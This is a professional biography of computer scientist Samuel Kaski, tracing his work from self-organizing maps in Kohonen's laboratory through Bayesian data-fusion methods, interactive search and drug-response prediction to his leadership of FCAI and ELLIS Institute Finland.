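# Samuel Kaski: a professional biography

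## Who is Samuel Kaski, and what did he learn in Kohonen's laboratory?

Samuel Kaski is a Finnish computer scientist who works on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He is a professor at Aalto University, outside Helsinki, and at the University of Manchester. He also directs the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a national research centre, and is the founding director of ELLIS Institute Finland. He became known for probabilistic methods for data that are scarce or come from several sources, many of them used in biology and medicine, and for systems that learn from their users' judgements. By his own count in *List of Publications* (2024), he had 346 peer-reviewed articles by the end of 2024, on subjects from drug response in cancer cells to web search.

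A probabilistic model describes how data arise and uses probabilities to express uncertainty. Bayesian inference means updating the probabilities of hypotheses as data come in. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having an illness, and a test comes back positive. If the test detects 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people, the doctor should raise the chance to 50 per cent. In the Finnish magazine article *Iso data kuriin ja järjestykseen* (Hotakainen, 2015), when asked what computational inference means in practice, Kaski began with statistical inference, which means deriving a model from the data. He had first trained in a method that attaches no probabilities to its results.

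### Kohonen and the Neural Networks Research Centre

Kaski wrote his doctoral thesis in the Neural Networks Research Centre at Helsinki University of Technology, now part of Aalto University. A neural network is a program built of many simple connected units that loosely resemble nerve cells and adjust to data. Teuvo Kohonen (1934–2021) headed the centre, and its purpose was research on his own innovations, according to *Teuvo Kalevi Kohonen*, a profile by the International Neural Network Society. From 1994 the centre was one of the first centres of excellence of the Academy of Finland, the state research funder.

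Kohonen took his doctorate in physics, led the construction of the first computer designed entirely in Finland, and began to think about learning machines during a visiting professorship in Seattle in 1968–69. In *Teuvo Kohonen* (Academia Scientiarum Fennica, 2022), Riitta Hari and Kohonen's former student Erkki Oja write that he worked out his algorithms alone, programmed small experiments himself, and needed a team mainly for large experiments on large data sets. They say he thought that ideas in basic research come from small groups with a good deal of freedom, and that he was reluctant to discuss an idea before it was ready or to join other people's projects.

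Kohonen had a strict rule that experiments must use measured data representing something real, never artificial data, Oja recalls in *Speaking in Code*, an Aalto University online exhibition. In the 1980s the group used speech because it could collect digital recordings fairly easily. It then moved on to text, which Kaski worked on with two of Kohonen's students, Timo Honkela and Krista Lagus. Kaski told Aalto University that Kohonen had set an encouraging example of pioneering research. When Kohonen retired in 1999, Oja took over the centre, which continued under another name, and Kaski later succeeded Oja.

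### The self-organizing map

The centre's best-known method was the self-organizing map (SOM), an algorithm that arranges many-dimensional data on a two-dimensional grid so that similar items lie close together. Kohonen introduced it in 1981–82. For example, in a table with one row per country and forty columns of statistics, each country is a point in a forty-dimensional space, which we can't picture directly. The SOM lays a grid of units over the data, and each unit *i* holds a model vector m_i, a list of forty numbers describing an imaginary country.

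The original algorithm takes the data one item at a time. For an item x it first finds the closest unit, c, also known as the winner. It then moves every unit some way towards x:

m_i ← m_i + h_ci (x − m_i)

The neighbourhood function h_ci lies between 0 and 1. It is largest for the winner, c, and shrinks with distance from c on the grid.

Suppose three units in a row hold the numbers 2, 5 and 9, and the input is 6. The middle unit is the closest, so it is the winner. With h = 0.5 for the winner and 0.2 for its neighbours, the winner moves half the distance to the input, from 5 to 5.5. The neighbours each move a fifth of the distance, from 2 to 2.8 and from 9 to 8.4. They move by the same fraction because each is one place from the winner on the grid, even though 9 is nearer to the input than 2 is. The gaps between adjacent units shrink from 3 and 4 to 2.7 and 2.9. Over thousands of inputs,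 these updates give adjacent units similar values, and the map becomes ordered.

Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, advises starting with a neighbourhood radius of about half the grid's diameter and reducing it over roughly a thousand steps, during which the overall order forms. Fine adjustment takes perhaps ten times as many steps. The radius should never reach zero, because then only the winner would move and the SOM could no longer order its units. It would become K-means clustering, a standard method that divides data into K groups around K averages. For practical work Kohonen recommends a batch version, which assigns all the data to their closest units at once, replaces each unit's vector with the average of the items in its neighbourhood, and repeats this a few to a few dozen times.

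By 2013, more than 10,000 publications had appeared on the SOM. According to Aalto University, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has since replaced the SOM as a research subject.

### The thesis of 1997

Kaski defended his thesis, *Data Exploration Using Self-Organizing Maps*, on 21 March 1997. It consists of an introduction and eight publications, most of them co-authored with Kohonen. The thesis begins with the problem of how large an aeroplane cockpit must be to fit a given share of potential pilots. The question is precise and the data are well understood, so more measurements give a better answer. When the data are not yet understood and the question is not well specified, more data can make the set harder to understand because the volume hides its structure. The thesis is about methods for this second situation, which statisticians call exploratory data analysis.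 These methods produce hypotheses that must be checked in a later, confirmatory phase.

Other methods for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane already existed. The main family, multidimensional scaling, places items so that the distances between them on the page match the original distances as closely as possible. Kaski argued that the SOM is meant to keep neighbours together instead. His example is a curved sheet in three-dimensional space. A method that preserves distances needs three dimensions to describe the sheet properly, but a SOM needs only two because its grid can bend to follow it. The drawback is that long distances are less reliable on a SOM than on a scaling plot.

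The first case study dealt with the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Each data item described the strength of several frequency bands at several places on the head over a short period. The map put different kinds of background activity, including muscle tension and eye movements, into different and more or less connected areas, even though the samples came from many people. An observer could watch a person's state change by following successive moments across the map. Kaski did most of the data preparation, map computation and visualization, while his co-authors, including Sirkka-Liisa Joutsiniemi, were mainly responsible for the medical side.

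Kohonen had the idea for the second study, and Kaski designed and carried out the practical part. In *Exploratory Data Analysis by the Self-Organizing Map*, Kaski and Kohonen (1996) arranged the countries of the world by World Bank indicators of health, education and other aspects of the standard of living. Many values were missing, so the algorithm compared each country with the map's units using only the available figures. Countries with too many gaps were left out of the training but could still be placed on the finished map. National income per head was not an input, but when Kaski plotted it on the map, it rose along the longer axis. This is a useful but modest check, since health and schooling tend to go with income anyway.

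The third study, on collections of documents, became the largest of the three and is the subject of the next part.

Kaski's most independent contribution in the thesis is a measure of map quality. The algorithm takes its samples in random order, so two runs on the same data can give different maps, and the SOM's own error function can compare only maps of the same size and neighbourhood. Kaski's measure uses the path from a data item to the closest unit and then along the map, from neighbour to neighbour, to the second-closest unit. The score is the average length of this path over many items, and lower is better. On the small map above, with units at 2.8, 5.5 and 8.4, an input of 6 is 0.5 from the closest unit, which is 2.9 from the second-closest, so the path length is 3.4. If the same units stood in the order 5.5, 2.8, 8.4, the path would have to run through 2.8, and its length would be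 8.8. The score therefore rises both when a map fits the data badly and when it folds over on itself.

A companion measure shows how differently two maps represent the same pairs of items, without ranking the maps. Kaski credits Lagus with seeing that such comparisons could matter, and says he mostly designed the measures and experiments himself. One use he had in mind was comparing the expertise of different parties to find out what they could learn from each other.

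The eighth publication extended a variant of the SOM that Kohonen had invented for finding features that stay the same when a pattern shifts or rotates. The theory was Kohonen's, apart from minor details. Kaski shared in the mathematical analysis and ran the experiments with Harri Lappalainen.

### WEBSOM: maps of documents

WEBSOM was the group's system for arranging texts on a map by subject, so that readers could browse a collection. It began with Honkela's idea of using a SOM in two stages. In the first stage, the program gave each word a random code, and a SOM took triplets of adjacent words from running text as input, so that words with similar neighbours landed in the same or nearby units. In the second stage, the program counted how many of a document's words fell in each unit of this word map, and a second SOM placed documents with similar counts close together.

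Kohonen devised the methods for computing very large maps. Kaski lists two ideas as predominantly his own. One was a fast way to encode documents by looking words up in a table and then smoothing the counts over neighbouring word categories. The other was to weight words by entropy, which measures how evenly a word is spread over different subjects, so that words common to every subject count for less. Most of the rest was joint work, and he states that the credit cannot be fully divided among the team.

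The thesis also reports an early result that weakened the case for the word map. A document can be represented by its word counts, with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, but tens of thousands of dimensions are too many to compute with. Kaski reduced them to far fewer by multiplying the counts by a fixed matrix of random numbers, a method called random projection. In effect, every word gets a random code, and a document becomes the weighted sum of its words' codes. Codes of different words hardly resemble each other, so two documents come out similar mainly when they share vocabulary. In a test on internet discussion groups, random projection separated the groups better than the word map did. Kaski called the finding preliminary, but it held up. Kohonen later credited him with showing that random projection works essentially as well as latent semantic indexing, the established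 technique for reducing the dimensions of word counts, with much less computation.

The project ended with a very large demonstration. In *Self organization of a massive document collection* (2000), Kohonen, Kaski and colleagues replaced the word map with random projection and applied the system to patent abstracts from the United States, Europe and Japan. The seven authors included Lagus and Jukka Honkela, who is a different person from Timo Honkela. Kohonen gives the size as 6,840,568 abstracts on a map of 1,002,240 units, or about seven abstracts per unit. Random projection reduced the vocabulary of 43,222 words to 500 dimensions. At one byte per number, the model vectors took up about half a gigabyte.

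The team first computed a small map, then enlarged it by inserting new units between the old ones and adjusted the result. The computation took six weeks, but a search took only seconds. For a query about laser surgery on the cornea, the system marked the twenty best-matching units, which lay so close together that their markers merged on the full map. The project showed convincingly that the SOM could work at this scale. It is weaker evidence that the SOM was the best tool for the job, because Kohonen and colleagues, whose own software had taken two years, built no rival system of the same size for comparison.

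### What the thesis says against the map

Kaski openly acknowledged the weaknesses of the SOM, his main tool. Its horizontal and vertical axes generally have no meaning, so a reader should interpret the map locally, from the items that lie next to each other. A map of a small data set may not hold for new data. The map also depends heavily on the choice and scaling of the variables, and later analysis cannot repair all the mistakes made there. The mathematics was also unsatisfactory, because the algorithm had proved extremely hard to analyse and, for continuous data, does not minimize any overall error function.

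A new competitor, the generative topographic mapping of Christopher Bishop and two colleagues, addressed the last of these points. It also fits a grid to data, but it is a probabilistic model, so an analyst can compare two maps by how probable each makes the data. Kaski conceded that neither the SOM's error function nor his own quality measure could be interpreted as such a probability. Even so, in 1997 he was not persuaded that the advantage would matter much in practice. The new method needed almost twice the computing time, and he expected the gap to widen on large problems. Most shortcuts for the SOM speed up the search for the closest unit, but the generative topographic mapping has no such search because every unit contributes to representing every item.

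## What did he work on as a professor in Helsinki and at Aalto, and with whom?

In the twenty years after his doctorate, Kaski held chairs at two universities and directed a research institute, and his research moved from maps to probabilistic models. His earlier chair was in bioinformatics and computational biology at the University of Helsinki. A University of Helsinki departmental presentation (2004) lists him under methods for analysing gene expression, the activity of genes in a cell. By the end of 2005 he had moved to a chair at Helsinki University of Technology, and Juho Rousu had taken over his previous post, according to the University of Helsinki's *Annual report 2005*. In 2007 the University of Helsinki still described his group's projects as divided between the two universities. Helsinki University of Technology became part of Aalto University in 2010.

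### Letting other data set the scale

In his thesis, Kaski had conceded that a self-organizing map depends heavily on how the analyst chooses and scales the variables. With Janne Sinkkonen and Jaakko Peltonen, he worked on a remedy called learning metrics, which uses a second kind of data to set the scale. Their 2001 article *Bankruptcy analysis with self-organizing maps in learning metrics* applied it to companies' financial figures, using whether each company went bankrupt as the second kind of data. Two companies count as far apart if their probabilities of bankruptcy differ a lot. If the risk climbs steeply with debt but hardly changes with turnover, the method stretches the map along debt and compresses it along turnover. The analyst still has to choose an outcome worth knowing about, but no longer has to guess how to weigh debt against turnover.

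Kaski kept using the self-organizing map for some years. According to the University of Helsinki's *Annual report 2006*, he, Peltonen and Merja Oja ran a project from 2003 to 2006 on the remains of ancient viruses in the human genome, funded by the Academy of Finland. They and their partners used a self-organizing map to find and display groups of related viral sequences. By then the group was also working on what the university called data fusion by modelling dependencies between data sets, which later became the group's best-known statistical method.

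### Directing HIIT and COIN

According to the University of Manchester, Kaski was vice director of the Centre of Excellence in Adaptive Informatics Research from 2006 to 2011. Erkki Oja led the centre, which succeeded Kohonen's.

On 1 August 2010 he also became director of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), a joint research institute of Aalto University and the University of Helsinki, for a five-year term. He succeeded Patrik Floréen, who had filled in after the long-term director, Heikki Mannila, left to become a vice president of Aalto. *Annual Report 2010* (Bingham and Lindén, 2011) shows that HIIT was then a mid-sized institute, with 175 person-years of work and 12.1 million euros in funding. About 83 per cent of the money was external, most of it won in competition, and each parent university contributed about one million euros in base funding. Funding had been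 9.0 million the year before, but Bingham and Lindén attribute part of the rise to new accounting rules and to two doctoral programmes that HIIT coordinated, one of which, in computational science, Kaski directed.

HIIT's research ranged from internet architecture to the law of virtual economies. Kaski led its programme in algorithmic data analysis, which included his own group, Statistical Machine Learning and Bioinformatics. Petri Myllymäki led the programme in algorithmic systems, and Giulio Jacucci led the one on people's use of technology. Both became Kaski's collaborators in research on search. Bingham writes in *Annual Report 2013* that HIIT's principle was to complement university departments rather than compete with them.

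The directorship was a full-time job, according to the University of Helsinki's *Petri Myllymäki to be director of HIIT*, and Kaski took leave from his professorship to do it. In early February 2015 he also became director of COIN, the Finnish Centre of Excellence in Computational Inference Research, which ran from 2012 to 2017. The change of director had been planned since COIN's founding. He told Aalto University that he would have more leadership duties until the summer, but that research must never stop. Myllymäki succeeded him at HIIT on 1 August 2015.

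Kaski then spent three months as a visiting researcher at Kyoto University, as Aalto University's *Presentation of professor* announced. In January 2016 he became an Academy Professor, a five-year post that the Academy of Finland funds so that a leading researcher can do research full time. There were 44 such posts across all disciplines, and he received one of eight new ones, according to Aalto University's *Samuel Kaski appointed Academy Professor*. He remained director of COIN.

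He planned to spend the five years developing methods for combining several data sources interactively, starting with personalised medicine. Doctors want to predict how a treatment will work using data from very few patients, sometimes only one, but with a very large number of measurements from each. His research at HIIT and Aalto had already approached this problem in two ways, by getting more out of related data and by asking people.

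### Group factor analysis

Group factor analysis is a probabilistic model that separates patterns shared between data tables from patterns found in only one. For example, a laboratory might measure the same cancer samples in several ways, with the activity of thousands of genes in one table and the response to a set of drugs in another. Patterns that appear in both tables may help to predict drug response. A pattern might appear in only one table because, for instance, a machine drifted between batches.

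For one sample, let x^(m) be its row of measurements in table m. The model is

x^(m) = W^(m) z + noise

Here each sample has a single z, a short list of hidden factors that all the tables share. The matrix W^(m) has one column per factor, showing how strongly that factor affects each measurement in table m. A Bayesian model also needs a prior, which describes what is plausible before any data come in. The prior here centres every column on zero and gives it its own variance. If a factor explains nothing in a table, inference shrinks the variance towards zero and the whole column with it, which switches the factor off for that table.

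In a simplified example with one gene, one drug, two factors and no noise, gene activity is 2z₁ + z₂ and drug response is 3z₁, so the second factor contributes only to gene activity. A sample with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 4 has a gene activity of 6 and a response of 3. Another with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 has an activity of 4 and a response of 6. In the raw numbers, higher gene activity goes with a weaker response. Once the analyst subtracts the second factor, the activities are 2 and 4, which rise with the responses of 3 and 6. In a real analysis, the analyst must estimate the factors and the columns together from many samples, and reports how uncertain they are.

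The method grew out of a long collaboration with Arto Klami. In 2008, Kaski and Klami published a probabilistic approach to detecting dependencies between data sets. They and Seppo Virtanen then developed a Bayesian version of canonical correlation analysis, a classical technique for finding what two tables have in common. Group factor analysis extends this to any number of tables. Virtanen, Klami, Suleiman Khan and Kaski presented it in *Bayesian group factor analysis* (2012), and a journal article followed in 2015, with Eemeli Leppäaho among the co-authors. Klami was a postdoctoral researcher at Aalto until the end of 2012 and is now a professor at the University of Helsinki, where his group works on inference from multiple sources, according to his page *Arto Klami*.

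The group used the model to compare the toxic effects of drugs across organisms and to connect the chemical structure of drugs with their effects on cancer cells. However, the model is linear, so it can miss a gene that matters only in combination with another. It also requires the same samples in every table, a requirement that Abhishek Tripathi, Klami, Kaski and Matej Orešič tried to relax with a method for matching up the rows. A shared factor is only a statistical pattern, which may come from a biological mechanism or equally from something that disturbed both sets of measurements.

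A related project looked for connections between whole studies. Biologists usually connect a new result to earlier ones through the papers written about them, and Kaski told Aalto University that he wanted them to rely more on the measurements themselves. In *Toward computational cumulative biology by combining models of biological datasets* (2014), Ali Faisal, Peltonen, Kaski and two colleagues assumed that each earlier data set already had its own model. They described a new data set as a weighted mixture of those models, where a large weight marked an earlier study as relevant. On a large collection of gene expression data, the method found relevant studies more accurately than keyword search did. It also revealed that the database listed the wrong publications for two data sets, which had strong links to many others but few citations.

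### Which drugs act on which cancer cells?

In 2012 the US National Cancer Institute and DREAM, a project that organises open prediction contests in biology, set a challenge on predicting drug sensitivity. James Costello, Laura Heiser and colleagues, including Kaski, reported the results in *A community effort to assess and improve drug sensitivity prediction algorithms* (2014). Entrants received six kinds of molecular data on 53 breast cancer cell lines (cancer cells kept growing in laboratories) and the measured responses of 35 of the lines to 28 drugs. For each drug, they had to rank the other 18 lines from most to least sensitive. The organisers kept the responses of those 18 secret so that nobody could adjust a method to fit them.

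A Finnish team that included Mehmet Gönen, Elisabeth Georgii, Muhammad Ammad-ud-din, Khan and Kaski produced the best of 44 algorithms. Their partners included Olli Kallioniemi, Krister Wennerberg and Tero Aittokallio of the Institute for Molecular Medicine Finland, and Antti Honkela (not Timo Honkela of the WEBSOM project).

The winning method was Bayesian multitask multiple kernel learning. A kernel is a table of similarities between cell lines. With 35 cell lines it has 35 rows and 35 columns, whether it is computed from fifty proteins or twenty thousand genes, so the large number of variables is less of an obstacle. The team computed kernels from the different kinds of data and from groups of genes known to work together, and the method learned how much weight to give each kernel. To predict how a new cell line responds to a drug, it adds up the new line's weighted similarities to the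 known lines, using coefficients learned for that drug. "Multitask" means that the method learns to predict responses to all 28 drugs together. The drugs share the kernel weights, so learning from one drug which data types are useful also helps predict responses to the other 27.

Costello and colleagues found that the top methods allowed for non-linear relationships and used knowledge of biological pathways. Gene expression was the most useful single kind of data, and adding other kinds improved the predictions. This supports combining sources, which Kaski's group had been arguing for on statistical grounds. The blind test makes the win credible, but the test set had only 18 cell lines, all from one type of cancer, and even the best rankings were only modestly better than random order. Cells in a dish also lack the immune system, blood supply and medical history of a patient.

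The winning method compares cell lines with each other, so it cannot predict the effect of a drug that nobody has tested. Gönen and Kaski addressed this in *Kernelized Bayesian matrix factorization* (2014). Their model fills in a table with drugs as rows and cell lines as columns, using similarities between drugs and between cell lines. It can estimate the effect of an untested drug from the effects of drugs with a similar chemical structure. Ammad-ud-din, Kaski and colleagues applied it to cancer drugs that same year.

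Kaski also took part in later DREAM challenges. One of them, which Solveig Sieberts and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2016, tested whether patients' genetic variants help predict who will benefit from a common class of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. The variants did not significantly improve predictions based on ordinary clinical information.

### Interactive intent modelling

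When samples are few, the person using the system can provide more information. Kaski's group began with unintentional feedback. In a 2009 article, *Can eyes reveal interest?*, Kaski, Antti Ajanki, Kai Puolamäki and others tried to infer a reader's interests from eye movements. At HIIT he then worked with Tuukka Ruotsalo, Jacucci, Myllymäki and Dorota Głowacka on a search engine for scientific literature that users could steer deliberately.

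They focused on exploratory search, in which a person enters an unfamiliar field and does not yet know the right words. With an ordinary search engine, such a person has to keep rewriting the query. In interactive intent modelling, the system estimates what the searcher is looking for, displays the estimate and lets the searcher correct it. The display, called the Intent Radar, is a disc of keywords. Keywords the system estimates to be relevant lie near the centre, and related keywords lie in the same direction from the centre. The searcher drags a keyword inwards to make it count more or outwards to make it count less, and the system updates the keywords and the list of articles.

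Each correction concerns one keyword, but the system has to draw conclusions about thousands. It describes every keyword by the documents in which it occurs, and assumes that keywords with similar descriptions have similar relevance. From the corrections so far it calculates an estimated relevance r_i for each keyword i, and an uncertainty s_i, which is large for keywords unlike any that the searcher has rated. It then ranks the keywords by

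r_i + c s_i

where c sets the value of trying something uncertain. Suppose "neural networks" has an estimate of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while "robot learning" has 0.7 and 0.3. With c = 1 the scores are 0.85 and 1.0, so the system promotes "robot learning". If the searcher likes it, the search has found a new direction. If not, the system has learned something from a single movement of the hand. With c = 0 it would go on offering variations on what the searcher had already approved.

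Ruotsalo, Peltonen, Kaski and colleagues tested the idea in *Directing exploratory search with interactive intent modeling* (2013). Thirty people carried out set information-seeking tasks using the radar, a simpler version that listed the estimated intents, or a conventional search system without such feedback. Interactive intent modelling significantly improved both participants' task performance and the quality of the information they retrieved. In a study with 20 participants, an earlier version, in which people also adjusted keywords, had done better than ordinary query-based search without taking more time. Głowacka, Ruotsalo and colleagues won a best paper award for it at the 2013 conference on intelligent user interfaces, according to Aalto University's *Statistical Machine Learning and Bioinformatics group's publications (until 2014)*. These are good results for set tasks in a laboratory,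 but weaker evidence about everyday use, where people may not bother to move keywords around. The researchers were also testing systems they had built themselves.

The group also tried to remove the need for hand movements. In *Natural brain-information interfaces* (2016), Manuel Eugster, Ruotsalo, Kaski and colleagues recorded the EEG of people reading Wikipedia articles. The system predicted from the signals which words the reader found relevant, used those words to model the reader's interests, and then used the model to retrieve more relevant articles from all of English Wikipedia. Kaski had already worked with EEG in his thesis.

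By 2017 Kaski and his colleagues were applying the approach to medicine again. In *Knowledge elicitation via sequential probabilistic inference for high-dimensional prediction*, Pedram Daee, Tomi Peltola, Marta Soare and Kaski studied how to make predictions from few samples and many variables with the help of an expert who knows something about which variables matter. Since an expert's time is limited, their algorithm first asks about the variables for which an answer should improve the predictions most. In experiments with simulated and real users, predictions improved after only a few answers. Kaski later extended this interest in users to AI assistants that model the person they help.

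### ELFI and the size of the record

Kaski worked with the statisticians Jukka Corander and Aki Vehtari, among others, on approximate Bayesian computation, which can be used to fit scientific models that exist only as simulators. An epidemiologist, for example, can write a program that simulates an outbreak for a given infection rate, but often cannot calculate how probable the observed cases are at that rate, which standard Bayesian inference requires. Approximate Bayesian computation instead runs the simulator with many different rates and keeps those that produce outbreaks resembling the real one. Their free software package ELFI, the Engine for Likelihood-Free Inference, lets scientists apply such methods to their own simulators. Jarno Lintusaari was the first author of the 2018 article that described it. One method in the package uses earlier runs to choose which parameter values to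 try next, which helps when a single run takes minutes or hours.

Kaski had listed 346 peer-reviewed articles by 30 December 2024. Of these, 148 were original journal articles and most of the rest were conference papers, which count as full publications in computer science. His h-index on Google Scholar was then 73, meaning that 73 of his publications had at least 73 citations each. The Millennium Technology Prize's undated profile, *Samuel Kaski*, gives a count of 390 peer-reviewed papers.

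## How did he come to lead FCAI, and what does he direct in Finland now?

In February 2017 Kaski took part in Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's panel on AI. That May, Mika Lintilä, Finland's minister of economic affairs, appointed a steering group to prepare a national AI programme, and Kaski was one of its university members. The aim was to make Finland a world leader in applying AI. In Aalto University's *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland's AI future*, he said that Aalto was a pioneer in research and education but still had a few things left to do.

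Aalto University and the University of Helsinki decided in March 2017 to found FCAI, and Aalto University (2017) announced the plan in October. Kaski, Klami, Myllymäki and Puolamäki were the contacts for it. Kaski had already run HIIT, a joint institute of the two universities, and COIN was to end that year. FCAI began work in 2018 with Kaski as its head. VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research organisation, became the third founder that year. FCAI expected VTT's industry contacts to help bring the universities' research into companies.

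### How FCAI works

In January 2019 FCAI became one of the Academy of Finland's flagships, research clusters that the Academy selects for their quality and their usefulness to society. The first grant was 8.3 million euros for four years, according to the University of Helsinki's *Significant boost for AI research from the Academy of Finland*. The second, of up to about 11 million, runs until the end of 2026. The flagship grants make up about 8 per cent of FCAI's total budget for the eight years, which is around 250 million euros.

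FCAI set out to develop AI that needs less data and that people can understand and trust. In 2019 it had five research programmes on methods. Two of them, on simulator-based inference (the field of ELFI) and interactive AI (systems that work with their users), continued Kaski's own research. The other three covered probabilistic modelling, deep learning from fewer examples, and privacy and security. A sixth programme, AI Across Fields, applied the methods in other disciplines.

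The programmes shared the goal of AI-assisted decision-making, design and modelling. For example, an AI assistant could suggest which molecule a chemist designing a drug might make next, and learn from the chemist's choices what the chemist is looking for. For its second term, FCAI added virtual laboratories, computational environments where researchers in a given field can use such tools. The pilots dealt with the environmental effects of city traffic, atmospheric modelling and drug development.

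FCAI's more immediately practical results include intelligent cranes, developed with the manufacturer Konecranes, and Twinify, a method that generates artificial research data that organisations can share without compromising anyone's privacy (FCAI, 2025).

### Size and outside evaluation

*Suomen tekoälykeskus FCAI* (Kaski, 2022), a presentation to a government working group on research and innovation, gives the most detailed figures. FCAI then had 60 professors with their groups and 440 partners among companies and public bodies, and it recruited about 150 people a year. About 30 people a year earned doctorates and about 200 earned master's degrees. At those rates, FCAI would meet its 2019–2026 target of 240 doctorates but fall somewhat short of its target of 1,800 master's degrees. About a quarter of its funding came from projects that involved companies.

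The director gave these figures while asking the government for more money. Outside evidence is more limited. The Academy of Finland's *Business partners pleased with cooperation in Finnish Research Flagships* (2022) describes a mid-term review of the first six flagships, including FCAI. In their first two years, the six together produced more than 4,000 publications, helped launch 160 companies and brought in five times as much EU money as flagship money. The published totals do not separate FCAI from the other five, whose subjects ranged from cancer medicine to wood-based materials.

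The Academy of Finland's *Strong scientific publishing and collaboration in competence clusters* also analysed citations, and found that Finnish research on the flagships' themes was already more influential than the world average before the flagship funding began. This supports the Academy's choice of subjects, but it also means that high citation counts alone cannot show what the funding added. The Academy used a machine-learning model to assign publications to themes, so the boundaries are approximate.

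### From a local unit to a national institute

ELLIS, the network of European machine learning researchers, announced its first local units at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. One of them was ELLIS Unit Helsinki, which FCAI hosts and Kaski came to direct. ELLIS later planned to expand a few units into institutes, and Kaski wanted one for Finland.

He made the case for an institute in his 2022 presentation. He said that companies could not find enough experts, and that this shortage was the greatest obstacle to their investment in research and development. An institute would attract experts from abroad, who would attract companies and investment. Finnish industry could then apply AI on a large scale and become more productive. It is fairly easy to count the experts who come, but much harder to check whether the institute makes industry more productive, because that depends on what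 companies do with the research.

In October 2024, the Ministry of Education and Culture committed 10 million euros a year for 2025–2028 and another 6 million to launch the ELLIS Institute, according to FCAI's *Finland is strongly investing in AI and establishing an ELLIS Institute* (2024). The foundation of Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish company Silo AI, promised 10 million for professorships, bringing the total to 56 million. Kaski welcomed the donation and said that "real benefits also require real private investment".

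ELLIS Institute Finland was founded in December 2024, according to FCAI, and began operating in 2025. It is the second ELLIS institute, after one in Tübingen, Germany. Aalto University coordinates it, and 13 Finnish universities were taking part by July 2025. VTT has since joined.

The first call for principal investigators, the researchers who lead their own groups, drew 360 applications. In August 2025 the institute announced nine appointments, or one for every forty applicants, according to HIIT's *ELLIS Institute Finland welcomes 9 new professors as principal investigators*. Six of the nine came from universities elsewhere in Europe and three from Canada. Each also became a professor at a Finnish university:

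- Aalto University: Qi Chen, Francesco Croce, Azade Farshad and Jiancheng Yang
- University of Helsinki: Andrew Cropper
- University of Turku: Shaoxiong Ji
- Tampere University: Simone Parisi
- University of Eastern Finland: Mikko Karttunen
- Åbo Akademi University: Michael Cochez

Their subjects range from logical reasoning to the simulation of materials. A tenth principal investigator had joined by the end of the year.

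Prime Minister Petteri Orpo attended the official opening in Turku on 17 November 2025. Kaski said there that the institute wanted to change how research and development is done, using improved machine learning methods that suit more kinds of problems, as ELLIS (2025) reported.

### How the institute differs from FCAI

The institute grew out of FCAI, and many of the same people work in both. The main difference is that FCAI is a programme with an end date, while the institute has no planned end. FCAI's three founders were all in the Helsinki region, whereas the institute creates professorships at universities across the country and belongs to a European network.

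FCAI's *ELLIS Institute Finland* sets out a ramp-up until 2026, growth from 2027 to 2031, and full operation from 2032. By then the institute should have about 200 researchers and spend about 30 million euros a year, which is close to FCAI's yearly average. The ministry has promised only a third of that sum, and only until 2028, so the plan depends on money the institute has yet to raise.

Kaski signed his December 2025 seasonal letter as director of both organisations (FCAI, 2025). He was still speaking as the institute's director in mid-2026, and FCAI's programme was to continue until the end of that year.

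In Aalto University's *ELLIS Institute Finland is launching machine learning fundamentals out of the lab*, from April 2026, he described a "scale-up phase" with 45 research groups. The institute had hired only ten principal investigators by then, so most of those groups must already have been in Finland. A second call for principal investigators had closed in January. In August ELLIS Institute Finland (2026) advertised for postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and opened a new track for researchers who want to turn their work into a company. The first of these researchers are due to start in early 2027.

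### The FINe-Health Foundry

The institute plans to have a few strategic areas, the first of which is health. Its main health project is the FINe-Health Foundry, which Kaski leads and which his group announced on 3 June 2026. It aims to build what the team believes will be the world's first nationwide foundation model for healthcare. A foundation model is a large AI system that learns general patterns from a lot of data and that people can then adapt to many tasks.

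Business Finland, the government's innovation funding agency, gave the project nearly five million euros for three years. The project was one of six chosen from almost 200 proposals. The seven principal investigators include Klami, Luigi Acerbi and Andrea Ganna of the University of Helsinki, and three of the institute's first nine recruits: Farshad, Yang and Ji. The University of Turku's *FINe-Health Foundry* gives the dates as October 2026 to September 2029.

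Finland is a good place to try this because its health records are centralised. According to Computer Weekly's *Finland bets industrial recovery on health AI, maths and quantum*, an earlier project, FinRegistry, combined 19 national data sources on all 5.6 million inhabitants, covering prescriptions, laboratory reports, clinic visits and family connections. The team will add genetic data on about a tenth of the population. Ganna says the model will be able to predict the risk of more than 200 conditions for every living person in Finland.

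Predicting risk is easier than advising on treatment. In an invented example, a drug lowers the risk of death from 50 to 40 per cent in severely ill patients and from 20 to 10 per cent in mildly ill ones. There are 100 patients in each group, and doctors give the drug to 90 of the severely ill and 10 of the mildly ill. Of the 100 people who take it, 37 die (36 severe cases and one mild). Of the 100 who do not, 23 die (5 severe and 18 mild). A model that learns only correlations will associate the drug with death, although the drug helps both groups. An analyst can compare equally ill patients if the records show how ill each one was, but often they do not show this fully.

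Kaski wants the project to move from correlations to reasoning about cause and effect. He told Computer Weekly that partial solutions exist, but that this is "far from being a solved problem". The data come from ordinary care, where doctors choose treatments for reasons that may not be recorded, so a larger database alone will not solve it.

Klami also said in the same article that a model sitting in a secure computing environment "does nothing". It has to fit into what doctors and planners do, and he said that much of this work is beyond a university research project. He expects the model to be used first in planning, for example to identify vulnerable groups or allocate budgets. Helping doctors make decisions would be harder because it raises ethical questions beyond the project's technical task.

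### How can a small country compete?

Kaski says people often ask him whether world-class research is feasible in Finland. The country cannot match the salaries that large technology companies offer AI researchers. In Aalto University's 2025 article *Keys to growth*, he pointed to Finland's early start in the field and the reputation that Kohonen and others had built. The article also mentions the LUMI supercomputer and Finland's reputation as a safe and egalitarian country as attractions. Thousands of people from around the world had applied for doctoral training in AI.

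His main answer is basic research. He said "no one has a crystal ball" when it comes to AI, so concentrating on one application would be short-sighted. He compared basic research to long-term, diversified investing, where most individual bets may fail but the whole does well over time. If the revolutions do not come, the country still has talented people working on the next opportunity.

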